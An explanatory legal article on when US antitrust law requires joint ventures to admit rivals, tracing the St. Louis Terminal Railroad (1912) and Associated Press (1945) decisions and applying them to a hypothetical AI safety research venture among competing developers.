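# When a research joint venture must admit rivals: the Associated Press doctrine and AI safety research

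## Why refusing a new member can break antitrust law

United States antitrust law protects competition between businesses, but it leaves competitors considerable room to cooperate. They often do so through a joint venture, a project that independent firms own or run together while competing elsewhere. The partners can usually choose whom to admit. Sometimes, though, courts have held that competitors broke the law by keeping another competitor out, and have ordered them to change their rules. The Associated Press doctrine is named after one such decision, made in 1945 against a news cooperative whose member newspapers could obstruct the admission of their local rivals.

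### Acting together and acting alone

Most of the relevant law is in two short sections of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890. Section 1 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Three bakeries break it if they agree on the price of bread. Section 2 bans monopolizing any part of trade, or attempting or conspiring to do so. A software maker with nearly all the sales in its market may break it by paying every retailer not to stock a rival program.

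Taken literally, Section 1 would outlaw almost any business contract, because every contract restricts what someone can do. Courts have therefore long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. A judge hearing a Section 1 case must decide whether independent businesses made an agreement and, if so, whether it restrained trade unreasonably, as Cross (2021) explains in *Antitrust Law*, a guide for federal judges.

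A single company may usually refuse to deal with a rival. Section 1 covers only agreements, and a firm acting alone makes none. Section 2 does cover a firm acting alone, but only if it monopolizes a market or threatens to. A manufacturer that builds a testing laboratory for its own products can therefore keep competitors out of it, and courts make only narrow exceptions for monopolists. But if five manufacturers build the laboratory together and agree to keep a sixth out, a court can examine the refusal under Section 1 even if the five are far from having a monopoly.

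In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why antitrust law treats joint action more strictly than action by a single firm. Joint action removes the independent decision-making that competition depends on. A customer or supplier turned down by one firm can try another, unless the firms have agreed to turn it down together. Also, if courts reviewed every restraint of trade by a single firm, they would have to judge almost all internal business choices, and firms afraid of lawsuits might compete less hard. Agreements are separate, identifiable acts that a court can forbid.

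The same case shows why competitors cannot escape Section 1 by setting up a company to act for them. The National Football League's teams had formed such a company in 1963 to license their names and logos. In December 2000 they authorized it to grant exclusive licenses. Reebok obtained a ten-year license for headwear, and American Needle, a cap maker, lost its license. The teams argued that they were a single enterprise when licensing and so had nobody to conspire with. The Court unanimously disagreed, because each team was an independently owned business with its own interests, and the teams competed for fans and players and could have competed in selling licenses. The licensing company's decisions were therefore the teams' joint decisions. On this reasoning, a vote on membership in a venture that competitors control is an agreement among those competitors, whatever the venture's legal form.

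Conduct can fall under Section 1 without violating it. The Court added that teams have to cooperate to produce football games at all, which gives them a good justification for many collective decisions. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether this restraint was reasonable.

### How courts decide what is unreasonable

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, a full inquiry into whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps. They would apply this rule, for example, if two store chains built a shared building and agreed which products each would sell there.

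The inquiry proceeds by shifting burdens of proof, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018):

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff must show that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

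An excluded firm would thus first have to show that its absence from the venture had harmed its customers by making products more expensive, scarcer or worse. The members might reply that they needed to protect their investment, and the outsider could then argue that an entry fee would have protected it just as well. Cross describes the final step, weighing harms against benefits, as the central part of the rule. Judges have had doubts about that step. Robert Bork, then on the federal appeals court in Washington, thought that courts would usually be unable to quantify the harms and benefits and compare them.

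Much depends on market power, the ability to keep prices up, or quality or output down, without losing too much business to rivals. The owner of the only ferry to an island has market power. A plaintiff can prove harm directly by showing that prices rose or that output or quality fell, but this evidence is often hard to separate from the effects of lawful conduct. A plaintiff can also prove harm indirectly, by showing market power and some evidence that the restraint harms competition. Courts commonly infer market power from a dominant share of a defined market, but only, as Cross notes, if newcomers face significant barriers to entry and existing competitors cannot quickly expand.

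*American Express* shows how hard the first step can be. The company's contracts barred merchants from steering customers toward other credit cards, and the plaintiffs proved that merchants' fees had gone up. The Court held, 5–4, that this was not enough. Because cardholders and merchants use the network together, the plaintiffs had to show harm in the market for card transactions as a whole, and the number of transactions had grown by 30 percent between 2008 and 2013. An excluded competitor would have one advantage over those plaintiffs, because earlier decisions on agreements among competitors had accepted direct proof of harm without a precise market definition. The majority said the *American Express* plaintiffs had to define the market because the contracts were between a card company and its merchants, which are at different levels of distribution.

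The plaintiff's own losses do not count as harm to competition. If a venture shuts out an inefficient producer and the remaining firms compete as hard as before, customers may lose nothing. This is a problem for many complaints about exclusion, because the easiest injury to prove is the plaintiff's own.

Courts skip the inquiry for a small class of agreements. Under the per se rule, they condemn an agreement without proof of its effects if experience has shown that agreements of its type nearly always harm competition. The standard example is price-fixing among competitors, as with the three bakeries. Defendants who can plausibly argue that their agreement makes production more efficient can generally move the case to the rule of reason, although Cross advises judges to be skeptical when the agreement fixes prices.

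Group boycotts do not fit neatly into either category. A group boycott, or concerted refusal to deal, is an agreement among firms not to deal with another firm. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop accused the chain store next door of conspiring with manufacturers and distributors to sell to the shop only on poor terms or not at all. The Supreme Court held that such conduct was unlawful per se. Later decisions narrowed the rule. Since 1985 a plaintiff has had to show features that make harm to competition likely, and since 1998 the per se rule has applied only to agreements between direct competitors. A venture that produces something of value can usually offer a plausible reason for choosing its members, so a dispute over admission will normally come under the rule of reason. Being a joint venture does not by itself entitle it to more lenient treatment. In a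 case about college sports, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) applied the ordinary rule of reason to the National Collegiate Athletic Association and observed that, even if the association was a joint venture, it had monopoly power.

### What a closed door protects and what it costs

The economic case against exclusion starts with rivals' costs. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed that courts ask whether a firm's conduct unavoidably and significantly raises its competitors' costs and, if so, whether those higher costs let the firm raise its own price above the competitive level. Suppose several makers of smoke alarms share a laboratory that tests each alarm for $1, while an outsider has to spend $3 on the same test, or $2 more per alarm. The members can now charge more if the outsider was the firm that kept prices down, but the price stays the same if the members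 still undercut one another.

Krattenmaker and Salop expected few claims to survive both questions. They wrote about contracts between buyers and suppliers and excluded agreements made solely among competitors, so their test applies to a joint venture by analogy. It still captures the distinction courts insist on, between harm to a rival and harm to competition.

The opposing concern is free-riding, which means sharing in the benefit of an investment without having borne its cost or risk. The shared store building comes from *Polk Brothers v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), a case Cross retells. One chain might pay for advertising, showrooms and staff to demonstrate its appliances. Its neighbor could leave the same appliances in their boxes, wait for customers to choose one next door, and offer a lower price. The first chain would soon stop giving demonstrations, and customers who valued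 the information would lose it. The appeals court accepted that preventing this was a legitimate purpose. The problem is worse in research because nobody knows beforehand which projects will succeed. If firms can wait for the results and then insist on joining at no cost, they have little reason to fund projects that may fail.

Admitting every rival can also reduce competition. Two ventures working on the same problem have to outdo each other. Once one venture has taken in the whole industry, that pressure is gone, and its members may lose nothing by producing a slow or mediocre result because no competitor has a better one. The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) recognized that competitors who combine their skills can bring better products to market sooner. They also warned that a collaboration can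 weaken its members' incentive to compete and help them collude by sharing sensitive information. Every new member adds to those risks. The guidelines are of limited help to an excluded firm because a footnote left effects on outside rivals out of the analysis, while reserving the agencies' right to act on them, and the agencies withdrew the document in December 2024.

A general duty to admit every applicant would therefore defeat some of antitrust law's aims. Complete freedom to exclude would too, at least when outsiders cannot compete without what the members have built and cannot build or buy a substitute.

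### What exactly the members are refusing

Distinguishing admission from access eases some of this tension. Admission makes the outsider a member that votes, helps set the research agenda and attends meetings, while access lets it use what the venture makes without joining. The alarm maker in the example needs its alarms tested at a fair price, which doesn't require a seat on the laboratory's board. Paid access also partly answers the free-riding objection, since the fee can include a share of past costs and risks, and it keeps one more competitor out of meetings where members exchange information. But the members still decide what the laboratory tests for and what it charges, and they can set both to suit themselves.

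Refusing membership also differs from forbidding members to deal with outsiders independently. If the alarm makers turn the newcomer away but leave each member free to sell it parts, license patents to it or join it in a second laboratory, the newcomer loses the use of one joint facility but can still bargain with every member separately. If the venture's rules ban those dealings as well, the members give up part of their independence in business outside the venture, and the newcomer may have no one left to deal with. Such a ban comes closer to the boycott in *Klor's*, where the shop lost the suppliers it depended on. It also needs its own justification, because a laboratory can often run well without such a ban. The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice took a similar view in 2000, when they reserved the right to assess individual agreements within a collaboration as well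 as the collaboration as a whole.

### Who can sue, and for what

The federal government can ask a court to stop a violation. If it wins, the court issues a decree that tells the defendants what they must do or stop doing, which in an exclusion case can include rewriting the membership rules. Violations of Sections 1 and 2 are also crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The Department of Justice prosecutes hard-core cartels such as price-fixing rings, and it is unlikely to bring criminal charges over a good-faith dispute about who may join a research project.

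The U.S. *Clayton Act* of 1914 lets private parties sue for three times the damage an antitrust violation does to their business or property, plus court costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. An excluded rival that proved $10 million in lost profits would collect $30 million. Customers can also sue, typically for what they overpaid. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue. A state's attorney general can seek triple damages on behalf of the state's residents, but not its businesses. If the government has already won a final judgment, later plaintiffs can use it as prima facie evidence, which stands unless the defendant rebuts it.

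An excluded firm may want admission more than money. Section 16 of the Clayton Act lets private parties seek a court order against threatened loss, so a rival can sue before exclusion has ruined it. The prospect of triple damages still influences members long before any trial, because a venture that misjudges its right to exclude may face claims from the excluded firm and its own customers at the same time.

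### The question for AI developers

Companies that compete to sell AI models could form a safety research venture to pool their work on testing models, securing them, and aligning them, which means getting them to behave as people intend. Some developers would be left out, perhaps small or foreign firms, or firms that release open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can download and run them. No court has decided whether the members could lawfully exclude these developers or, if not, on what terms they would have to admit them.

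## The St. Louis railway terminals, 1912

The oldest of the main cases concerned the bridges, ferries and connecting tracks that took trains across the Mississippi River at St. Louis. Fourteen of the twenty-four railroads that reached the city jointly owned nearly all the crossings, and the other ten had to use them. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this arrangement violated Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act. The Court let the owners keep their combined system, but only if they opened it to every railroad that wanted to join or use it.

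### Three ways across the river

St. Louis lies on the Missouri side of the Mississippi, and none of the twenty-four railroads that served it ran through the city. About half came from the east and ended on the Illinois side. The others ended in the city or on its northern edge. The river was so large that the railroads could not each afford to build a bridge. Laying track on the city side was also difficult because hills rose close to the bank. Railroads from the west came in through the narrow valley of Mill Creek, which had no room for more tracks.

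A railroad with freight for the other bank therefore needed somebody else's bridge or boat. By 1890 it could choose among three independent systems:

- The Wiggins Ferry Company carried railroad cars across by boat and owned several miles of the Illinois riverfront.
- The Eads Bridge, which opened in 1874, led into a tunnel under the hills to the Mill Creek valley.
- The Merchants' Bridge opened farther north in 1890, with its own connecting lines on both banks.

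Any railroad could use either bridge by paying the same toll as the others. But a train also had to get from its own tracks to the bridge, and whoever owned the short connecting lines could decide who reached it and at what price.

In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and six railroads formed the Terminal Railroad Association, which took over the Eads Bridge system, including the tunnel and the union passenger station. Congress had tried to keep a second bridge, the Merchants' Bridge, independent by barring shareholders in any other bridge company from owning its shares. Congress later repealed the ban, and the association gained control of the bridge in 1893.

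The ferry was the only one of the three crossings that the association did not yet control. In 1902 (1892 in the Court's opinion), the Rock Island railroad, which wanted its own entrance to the city, began buying the ferry company's shares. The association's owners bid against it. Reiffen and Kleit, then economists at the Federal Trade Commission, calculated in *Terminal Railroad Revisited* (1989) that the association paid an average of about $782 a share for 9,500 of the 10,000 shares. The government later valued the shares at $300 each. The two sides settled while the outcome was still in doubt. The Rock Island gave up its ferry shares at cost and became a joint owner of the association's whole system, which now included all three crossings.

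### A veto for every owner

By the time the federal government sued in 1905, the association had fourteen owners with equal shares, and each chose one director. Under their contract, another railroad could join only if every director agreed, so any owner could veto the admission of a competitor. The directors also set the price of joining.

The owners had also promised to send all their river-crossing traffic over the association's facilities forever. Together they controlled about a third of the country's railroad mileage, so anyone planning a new bridge would have had trouble finding enough customers.

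Outsiders could use the terminals, apparently at the same charges as the owners, but they had no contractual right to do so and no say in running the system.

In its *Appellees' Statement and Brief* (1911), the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis told the Court that it had never refused an application for ownership, that its charges only covered its costs, and that it paid no dividends. It also argued that a single system was more efficient, because with three separate companies a freight car crossing the city might have to change hands several times and need a new engine, crew and inspection each time. It said a single network also let every railroad reach every factory, so more railroads could compete for each factory's freight.

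The government asked for a breakup. Four federal judges heard the case and split two to two, which meant dismissal, and the government appealed.

### Why the Court found a violation

The Court accepted that shared terminals could be very useful to the public. Whether a combination was lawful depended on how much control the owners had gained over facilities that commerce had to use, how they had gained it, and what they did with it.

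The Court said that independent companies could ordinarily combine to acquire terminals "for their common but exclusive use", and could admit other companies on terms or exclude them altogether. An outsider that found the terms too harsh could normally build its own terminals. But the Court based its decision largely on the "extraordinary" situation at St. Louis, where it believed that an outsider had no other practicable way in. This limits how much the case can help an excluded competitor.

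The owners' own lawyers wrote that other railroads used the association's terminals because the cost of building adequate ones was prohibitive for any single company. They argued that geography, not the owners, was forcing outsiders to use the system. The Court answered that before the mergers an outsider could at least choose among three systems, each of which was also a possible way in for a newcomer like the Rock Island. Geography might be a good reason to have one system, but it also meant that the system had to serve every railroad impartially.

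The Court found a violation because some of the railroads that depended on the crossings owned all of them, and so could exclude the others or dictate terms to them. No railroad had to show that the association had turned it away, and the Court conceded that the owners might not have used their full power against outsiders. In the Court's view, the owners had shown that power when the Rock Island tried to enter the city independently.

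The Court also objected to two of the association's practices. The association added a special charge to cross-river freight that originated within roughly a hundred miles, but exempted freight that started in East St. Louis, on the Illinois bank. A manufacturer in St. Louis paid more to ship goods east than a competitor across the river. The association also required railroads to bill cross-river freight to East St. Louis and then issue a second bill for the rest of the journey.

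The remedy drew partly on the testimony of the association's main witness, a railroad engineer named Albert Perkins. He testified that a large city should have a single terminal system as far as possible, but that every railroad using it should be a joint owner and that it should not be run for profit.

### What the decree required

Instead of ordering the breakup that the government wanted, the Court gave the owners ninety days to propose a new contract. It had to meet seven conditions:

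1. Any existing or future railroad can become a joint owner, on just and reasonable terms that give it the same benefits and burdens as the present owners.
2. A railroad that does not want to become an owner can still use the terminals, at charges as close as possible to what the owners pay.
3. The owners are free to use other companies' facilities.
4. The association stops the double billing at East St. Louis.
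5. It drops the special charge on nearby freight unless it charges similar freight from farther away equally.
6. A railroad that cannot agree with the association on terms for ownership or use can take the dispute to the federal district court.
7. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railroads, keeps all its powers over rates and billing.

If the owners failed to agree on such a contract, the court would split the association back into three systems and bar the owners from controlling any of them.

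The first two conditions gave outsiders a choice between admission as owners and access as users. Both options required payment, which limited free-riding. A user had to pay its share of the costs, and a new owner also had to help cover any shortfall in the association's income, as the existing owners did.

In 1914, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri issued the final decree in *United States of America vs. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis*. The decree struck out the owners' veto and their promise to use only the association's crossings. It also guarded against the owners defeating an applicant by delay. If a dispute over terms reached the court, the judges could admit the applicant immediately, provided it gave security for what it might owe.

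The government still wanted to break up the association. It argued that the new contracts needed its consent, and that without that consent the association must automatically be dissolved. In a second decision, *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The Court ruled that only the owners had to agree to the contracts, and that the ones they had signed were adequate.

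The government had also asked the courts to control the association's future charges. The Court refused because Congress had given that job to the Interstate Commerce Commission. The decree limited the association to terminal work, but the Court changed it to also allow traffic that stayed entirely on the association's own lines. Without this change, the decree might have stopped the association from hauling goods between two factories on its tracks or carrying laborers from Granite City, Illinois, to St. Louis. More than fifty petitioners had warned that such a ban would damage or destroy their businesses.

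Equal ownership did not settle who should pay for what. In 1920, four owners whose lines came from the west complained that the other ten used their majority on the board to make them pay for moving westbound freight across the river. The district court agreed and found the association and the ten railroads in contempt of the decree. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in 1924 because the decree did not set charges or divide them among the railroads, so nobody had disobeyed it. The complaint belonged before the Commission. If a court ordered access to a venture in an unregulated industry, there would be no such agency, and the court might have to settle fee disputes itself.

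The decree stayed in force for more than a century. In 2019 the Justice Department, in *United States of America v. M. J. Elliott, et al*, asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri to end it because of its age and changes in railroad markets and regulation. The court did so in its *Order Terminating Final Judgments* (2020), which closed fourteen old antitrust cases at once.

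### Did the owners shut anyone out?

Later courts and commentators made the case the classic example of an essential facility, an asset that rivals need in order to compete and cannot practically duplicate. Reiffen and Kleit went through the briefs and trial evidence and found that the association had neither denied outsiders access to the terminals nor charged them more. Some accounts say that it did deny access, or that it could charge outsiders more. But the government never accused the association of denying a railroad the use of its terminals, and a government witness who had been the association's general manager testified that all railroads could use them on exactly the same terms.

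Reiffen and Kleit argue that the owners had no reason to shut anyone out. Suppose a merchant will pay up to $10 to bring a ton of coal into St. Louis, and hauling it as far as the river costs a railroad $7. A company that controls every crossing can charge $3, whichever railroad does the hauling. If an outside railroad can do the job for $6, the company can charge it up to $4, so it can earn more by letting that railroad cross than by turning it away.

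On this account, the harm came from a horizontal monopoly, formed by combining competitors that sell the same service. Merging the crossings let the association raise prices for owners and outsiders alike. Its charges fit this explanation. It collected 2 cents per hundred pounds on freight between St. Louis and places to the east, which had no good alternative route. It did not collect this charge on freight passing through St. Louis, since that freight could have crossed the river at another city, or on freight to and from the South, which could use a bridge at Memphis.

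If Reiffen and Kleit are right, opening the association to new owners did little for shippers. A new owner would share in the monopoly profits, but nothing would make the association lower its prices. A breakup would have dealt with the monopoly directly. Few railroads wanted to become owners. Reiffen and Kleit found one new owner in the association's 1914 annual report, but a later historian dated the next application to seventeen years after the decision.

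Their reading also limits how far the case applies to other joint ventures. The fourteen railroads had bought crossings that used to be alternatives to one another. Competitors that build something new together and leave existing alternatives alone do not remove competition in the same way.

A weak point in the economic argument, however, is its assumption that the association could take its full profit through its charges. Reiffen and Kleit accept that a monopolist may gain from excluding rivals if regulation keeps its price down, because it can then make the profit in a related business. The owners' contract limited the association's charges to its costs, and in 1906 the Interstate Commerce Commission gained the power to enforce maximum rates. If those limits worked, the owners could have profited by keeping competing railroads out. But the limits may not have worked well, since the association's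 accounts show profits averaging 19.5 percent of revenue between 1906 and 1909, although Reiffen and Kleit warn that accounting figures are a poor measure of true profit.

Brown (2022), the historian mentioned above, supports part of their account in *The "Rule of Reason" and an Unnatural Monopoly*. The operators of the Eads Bridge and the ferry had been fixing prices together since 1877, and the operator of the Merchants' Bridge joined them as soon as it opened. The association bought the Merchants' Bridge and the ferry when other railroads were close to taking them over. New owners might have started to compete, so the purchases protected the price-fixing arrangement by turning it into a single company.

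But Brown also found that the association did shut out a company. In 1906 the Illinois Traction System, an electric railway with about 400 miles of routes, asked to connect its tracks to the Merchants' Bridge, and the association refused. Brown suspects it refused because the newcomer competed strongly with the Wabash, one of the association's owners. This contradicts Reiffen and Kleit's conclusion that the association denied access to no one. It does not undermine their reading of the lawsuit, because neither the government nor the Court relied on the refusal.

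Illinois Traction then built its own bridge, the McKinley, which opened in 1910, well over a year before the Court declared it practically impossible for a railroad to enter St. Louis without the association's facilities. Brown concludes that collusion, rather than geography, had held back competition. The bridge shows that the Court overstated its case. It is weaker evidence that every outside railroad could have done the same, since construction took three years and the company also needed land and tracks on both banks. The point matters because, under the Court's reasoning, the owners would ordinarily have been free to exclude outsiders who could practicably have built another way into the city.

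## The Associated Press, 1945

The Associated Press (AP) did not control access to news the way the St. Louis railroads controlled the river crossings. A newspaper that AP turned away could buy national and foreign news from two other large agencies, and some successful papers did. In *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held that AP's membership rules violated the Sherman Act, because they let member newspapers obstruct the admission of their own competitors. The judges who ruled against AP gave different reasons, and the decision's scope depends on which of them one follows.

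### How AP gathered and shared news

AP was a nonprofit cooperative of newspaper publishers, incorporated in New York in 1900. Each member sent AP the news of its own district, and AP edited it and sent it to the other members. AP also had its own reporters and exchanged news with foreign agencies. Members paid regular assessments based mainly on the population they served. The trial court found that no newspaper could afford to cover the world's news alone.

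By the time of the lawsuit, AP was the country's largest news agency. In the lower court's decision, *United States v. Associated Press*, Judge Learned Hand (1943) counted 94 U.S. news bureaus, 290,000 miles of leased wires and more than 100,000 people gathering news for AP, most of whom worked for its members or for affiliated agencies. AP spent about $12 million a year, while its main competitor, United Press (UP), spent nearly $7 million in 1941. International News Service (INS) was smaller. More than 300 newspapers took both AP and UP, so the shares below overlap.

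| Share of U.S. daily newspapers served | AP | UP |
|---|---|---|
| Morning papers | 81% | 40% |
| Circulation of morning papers | 96% | 64% |
| Evening papers | 59% | 45% |
| Circulation of evening papers | 77% | 65% |

Of the 64 morning papers that sold more than 50,000 copies, only the *Chicago Sun* was outside AP. It had never succeeded in joining.

### What a competitor had to do to join

AP's by-laws barred it from supplying news to non-members. They also barred members from giving anyone else their "spontaneous" news, such as reports of fires and accidents, as opposed to stories a paper had uncovered on its own initiative. A member that broke the rules risked a $1,000 fine, suspension or expulsion. As a result, 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, with about 83 percent of total circulation, were under contract not to supply non-members with AP's news or their own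 spontaneous news.

Joining AP was easy for a newspaper that competed with no existing member. The board could elect it without charging anything. A newspaper counted as a competitor if it published in the same city and the same "field" (morning, evening or Sunday) as a member. The board could elect a competitor only if the members it competed with consented. Otherwise, the applicant had to:

1. win a majority of the votes cast by AP's regular members;
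2. pay 10 percent of all the regular assessments that members in its city and field had paid since October 1, 1900;
3. give up any exclusive rights it had to other news or picture services and, if a competing member asked, have those services supplied to that member on the same terms.

AP passed the payment on to the applicant's competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court put the price of entering the morning field at $1,432,142.73 in New York and $416,631.90 in Chicago. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1942) gives the same figures, as of July 1, 1942, when the by-law also set a minimum payment of three times the current yearly assessments. AP dropped the minimum after the government sued, and Hand listed the New York price, for morning and Sunday, as $824,333.82. Some UP contracts similarly entitled a customer to a payment from any competitor that later wanted the service, but none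 of the amounts Hand listed exceeded $70,000.

An earlier AP, incorporated in Illinois, had stricter rules that gave some members an outright veto over competitors' admission. After the Illinois Supreme Court held in 1900 that this restrained trade, the publishers moved the organization to New York and replaced the veto with a "right of protest", which the members could override only by a four-fifths vote. The members lowered that threshold to a majority in 1942, when the Justice Department was already investigating.

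Hand thought that even a majority vote favored existing members. Most of the voters would not compete with the applicant, but each knew it would want the others' support if one of its own competitors ever applied. He also rejected AP's explanation that the payment bought the newcomer a share of AP's assets. Newcomers that competed with no existing member got the same share for free, and AP had not based the payment on the share's value. His objections would be much weaker against an entry fee that every new member paid and that reflected the value of what it received.

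The government also argued in its complaint that AP as an organization benefited from new members, who supplied more local news and shared its costs, but gave up those benefits to protect individual members from competition. No court ruled on this argument, but it fits the by-laws, which made joining difficult only for competitors.

### A decision without a trial

The government asked for summary judgment, in which a court decides a case without a trial because the parties do not dispute any fact that matters. Its complaint alleged that from 1900 to 1928 AP's members voted on more than 100 applicants who faced a protest and admitted only six, and that they rejected all four such applicants who reached a vote between 1929 and 1941. Hand disregarded this history because AP had a right to contest it at a trial, so the courts judged the by-laws mainly as written.

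The three-judge trial court ruled for the government by two votes to one in October 1943. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in June 1945 by five to three, with one justice not taking part. Justice Hugo Black wrote the Court's opinion, but only three other justices joined his explanation of why the by-laws were unlawful. Justice Felix Frankfurter cast the fifth vote for reasons closer to Hand's.

### Black's opinion: the power of the group

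AP argued that people who create something can decide whom to share it with. Black agreed that an owner can generally sell or withhold its property. But the publishers had not acted as separate owners, because each had promised the others to keep its news from outsiders. A Cleveland paper that outsells a newcomer because it has better reporters has won by its own efforts. In Black's view, members could not credit their own "enterprise and sagacity" if they won because more than a thousand publishers elsewhere had agreed to sell the newcomer nothing.

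AP also pointed out that newspapers could manage without it. Black replied that the Sherman Act would become "a dead letter" if it protected only access to indispensable things. He added that an agreement can be unlawful even if it leaves some competition, and that a paper without AP's service was "more than likely" to be at a disadvantage. His wording suggests that AP's 96 percent share was of all newspaper circulation, but the figure covers only morning papers. He also noted that in 26 cities, the existing papers' contracts with all three agencies would require a new paper to pay large sums for any of the services. UP's and INS's contracts were part of that barrier, so AP's by-laws were not its only cause.

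Black held that the by-laws restrained trade on their face. He did not require proof that they had already hurt anyone, though he thought the undisputed evidence probably showed that they had. He added in a footnote that other purposes would not have made them lawful, because good motives do not excuse a violation. Courts today consider procompetitive reasons under the rule of reason, but members still cannot defend an exclusion merely by showing that they meant well.

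The publishers also claimed protection under the First Amendment's guarantee of a free press. Black answered that freedom to publish does not include freedom to combine to keep others from publishing.

Black's reasoning is hard to place in today's antitrust categories. He used the language of the rule of reason when he accepted that some exclusive arrangements might be reasonable, such as a reporter's contract with one newspaper or a news exchange between papers in two cities. But he did not fully investigate the market, and he compared AP's by-laws to boycotts in the tile, lumber and clothing trades.

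### Hand and Frankfurter: the public's interest in news

Hand, by contrast, had thought a court had to weigh the members' interests against the harm to the public. He admitted that newspapers had thrived without AP and that some people in the business preferred UP. But he called monopoly "a relative word", because most monopolists can only handicap their competitors, not shut them out completely. He thought it might be enough that AP was the largest and most popular agency and that many publishers believed it was the best, even if it wasn't.

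Hand said that if AP had produced steel or clothes, it would have been hard to decide whether the outsiders' handicap outweighed the members' claim to what their work had produced. He resolved the question by relying on the public's interest in getting news from many sources. Reporters and editors choose which events to cover and how to describe them, so two agencies' reports are never interchangeable. Readers could lose something even if another paper in their city already carried AP's reports, because one editor might put a story on the front page and another might bury or shorten it.

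Frankfurter agreed. "Truth and understanding are not wares like peanuts or potatoes", he wrote, and he considered it irrelevant that AP had competitors.

Black's reasoning carries over to other industries more easily than theirs. He treated publishers like businesses that sell food or steel, while Hand left open what would happen to a combination that made ordinary goods. An AI developer shut out of a safety research venture could cite Hand's more general statement that courts must assess the public importance of the restricted activity. The venture's members could reply that Hand was concerned with the diversity of news, which he tied to the First Amendment.

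Hand's reply to one objection is unconvincing. AP's side had warned that if everyone could join, AP might drive out the other agencies. Hand thought this unlikely and said that even if it happened, it would not harm the public, because the monopoly would exclude no one. But an agency without competitors could still become slow or careless. His reply is also hard to reconcile with his own argument that readers need several independent accounts of the same events.

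### Douglas: no duty to serve everyone

Justice William Douglas joined Black's opinion but wrote separately to explain that he read the decision narrowly. The decree banned discrimination against competitors of AP's members and required AP to undo the effects of past discrimination, but it did not order AP to serve all applicants. If AP undid those effects and then froze its membership at a given size, Douglas wrote, the case would raise "quite different problems".

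Douglas said the 1945 decision would not settle whether AP could lawfully admit the papers it had wrongly kept out and then close its list at 1,500 members, whether or not the next applicant competed with anyone. He thought the Court would have to consider a general duty to serve only if the government proved a monopoly, which it had not done. He described the St. Louis decree as an exception to the usual practice of breaking up monopolies.

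### The dissents: protecting what the members had built

Justice Owen Roberts, joined by Chief Justice Harlan Stone, began with two publishers who hire a reporter together and agree to keep the reports to themselves. He assumed nobody would call this illegal and could not see why it became illegal when many publishers did it. AP withheld only its own reports, and anyone could send a reporter to the same events. In 1915 the U.S. Attorney General had advised that newspapers could form such an association and choose their associates as long as they did not try to stop members from using rival agencies, and AP did not stop them.

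Roberts also thought the evidence favored AP. UP and INS, with their affiliates, had together spent over $5 million more than AP in 1942. Nobody had identified a newspaper that failed to open or had to close because it lacked AP's service. Thirteen of twenty-three newspaper people who gave sworn statements said a paper could succeed without it. Roberts said the Court had to accept these statements as true because there had been no trial. Hand himself had noted that the New York *Daily News* reached a circulation of 1.2 million before it joined. UP and INS also sold exclusive rights, and Roberts found no significant difference between their practices and AP's.

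Roberts thought the Court had turned AP into a public utility, a business that must serve everyone on equal terms, while denying it. Judges would now have to examine every refusal to deal with a newspaper. He believed only Congress should impose a duty to serve everyone. He also feared that the decree would leave the country with one dominant agency and lead to government control of the news.

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting separately, would have accepted the Court's result if the government had proved that AP was trying to destroy competition or was bound to stifle it unreasonably. He thought it had not, and he wanted a trial. The boycotts that Black cited had involved some coercion or unfairness. Lumber retailers, for example, had forced wholesalers to stop selling directly to consumers by refusing to buy from those who did. AP's members had simply kept an advantage they had earned. Murphy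 worried that a ruling based on guesswork would help a future government interfere with the press. But he saw little justification for AP's contract with the Canadian Press, which gave AP exclusive rights in the United States to the only comprehensive Canadian news service. He also suspected that the ban on members selling their local news would prove unreasonable.

The dissenters' complaint about evidence would be stronger under today's rule of reason, because the government had not shown that readers paid more or got worse newspapers. The dissenters had a weaker answer to the way the by-laws singled out competitors. Protecting the members' investment could explain a charge on all newcomers, but not why a competitor might owe more than a million dollars while a newcomer in a city without members paid nothing. Roberts's example of the shared reporter also leaves out that AP's members had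 agreed to withhold the news each had gathered separately, as well as the news they had paid for together.

### What the decree forbade and allowed

In its *Judgment* (1944), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York canceled the admission rules and permanently banned any others with a similar purpose or effect. AP could still restrict admission, on two conditions:

- Members in the applicant's own city and field could not impose or waive any condition on its admission.
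- The by-laws had to state that AP would not consider how admission would affect the applicant's ability to compete with those members.

These protections covered only applicants that published newspapers in the United States or its territories.

The court also suspended three other restrictions: the rule that AP could supply only members, the rule that members could give their spontaneous news only to AP, and AP's exclusive rights under the Canadian Press contract. It found these unlawful only in combination with the admission rules, and AP could ask the court to restore them once it had changed those rules. Hand explained that news loses its value once someone else has published it, so AP could fairly stop members from giving it away.

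The government wanted permanent bans on all these restrictions, but all eight justices who heard the case refused to extend the decree. AP amended its by-laws on November 28, 1945. Two months later, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York lifted the bans on the three other restrictions in its *Modification of Judgment* (1946). It also suspended the ban on the old admission rules as long as the new by-laws remained in effect. AP could again reserve its news for members and require them to keep their spontaneous news within AP.

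This was much less than outsiders had won in St. Louis, where a railroad could use the terminals without joining and ask a court to settle the terms. The AP decree set no price for joining and, once AP had complied, left non-members with no right to its news. It also did not guarantee admission, so a paper that AP rejected for being unable to pay its assessments would have had no obvious claim.

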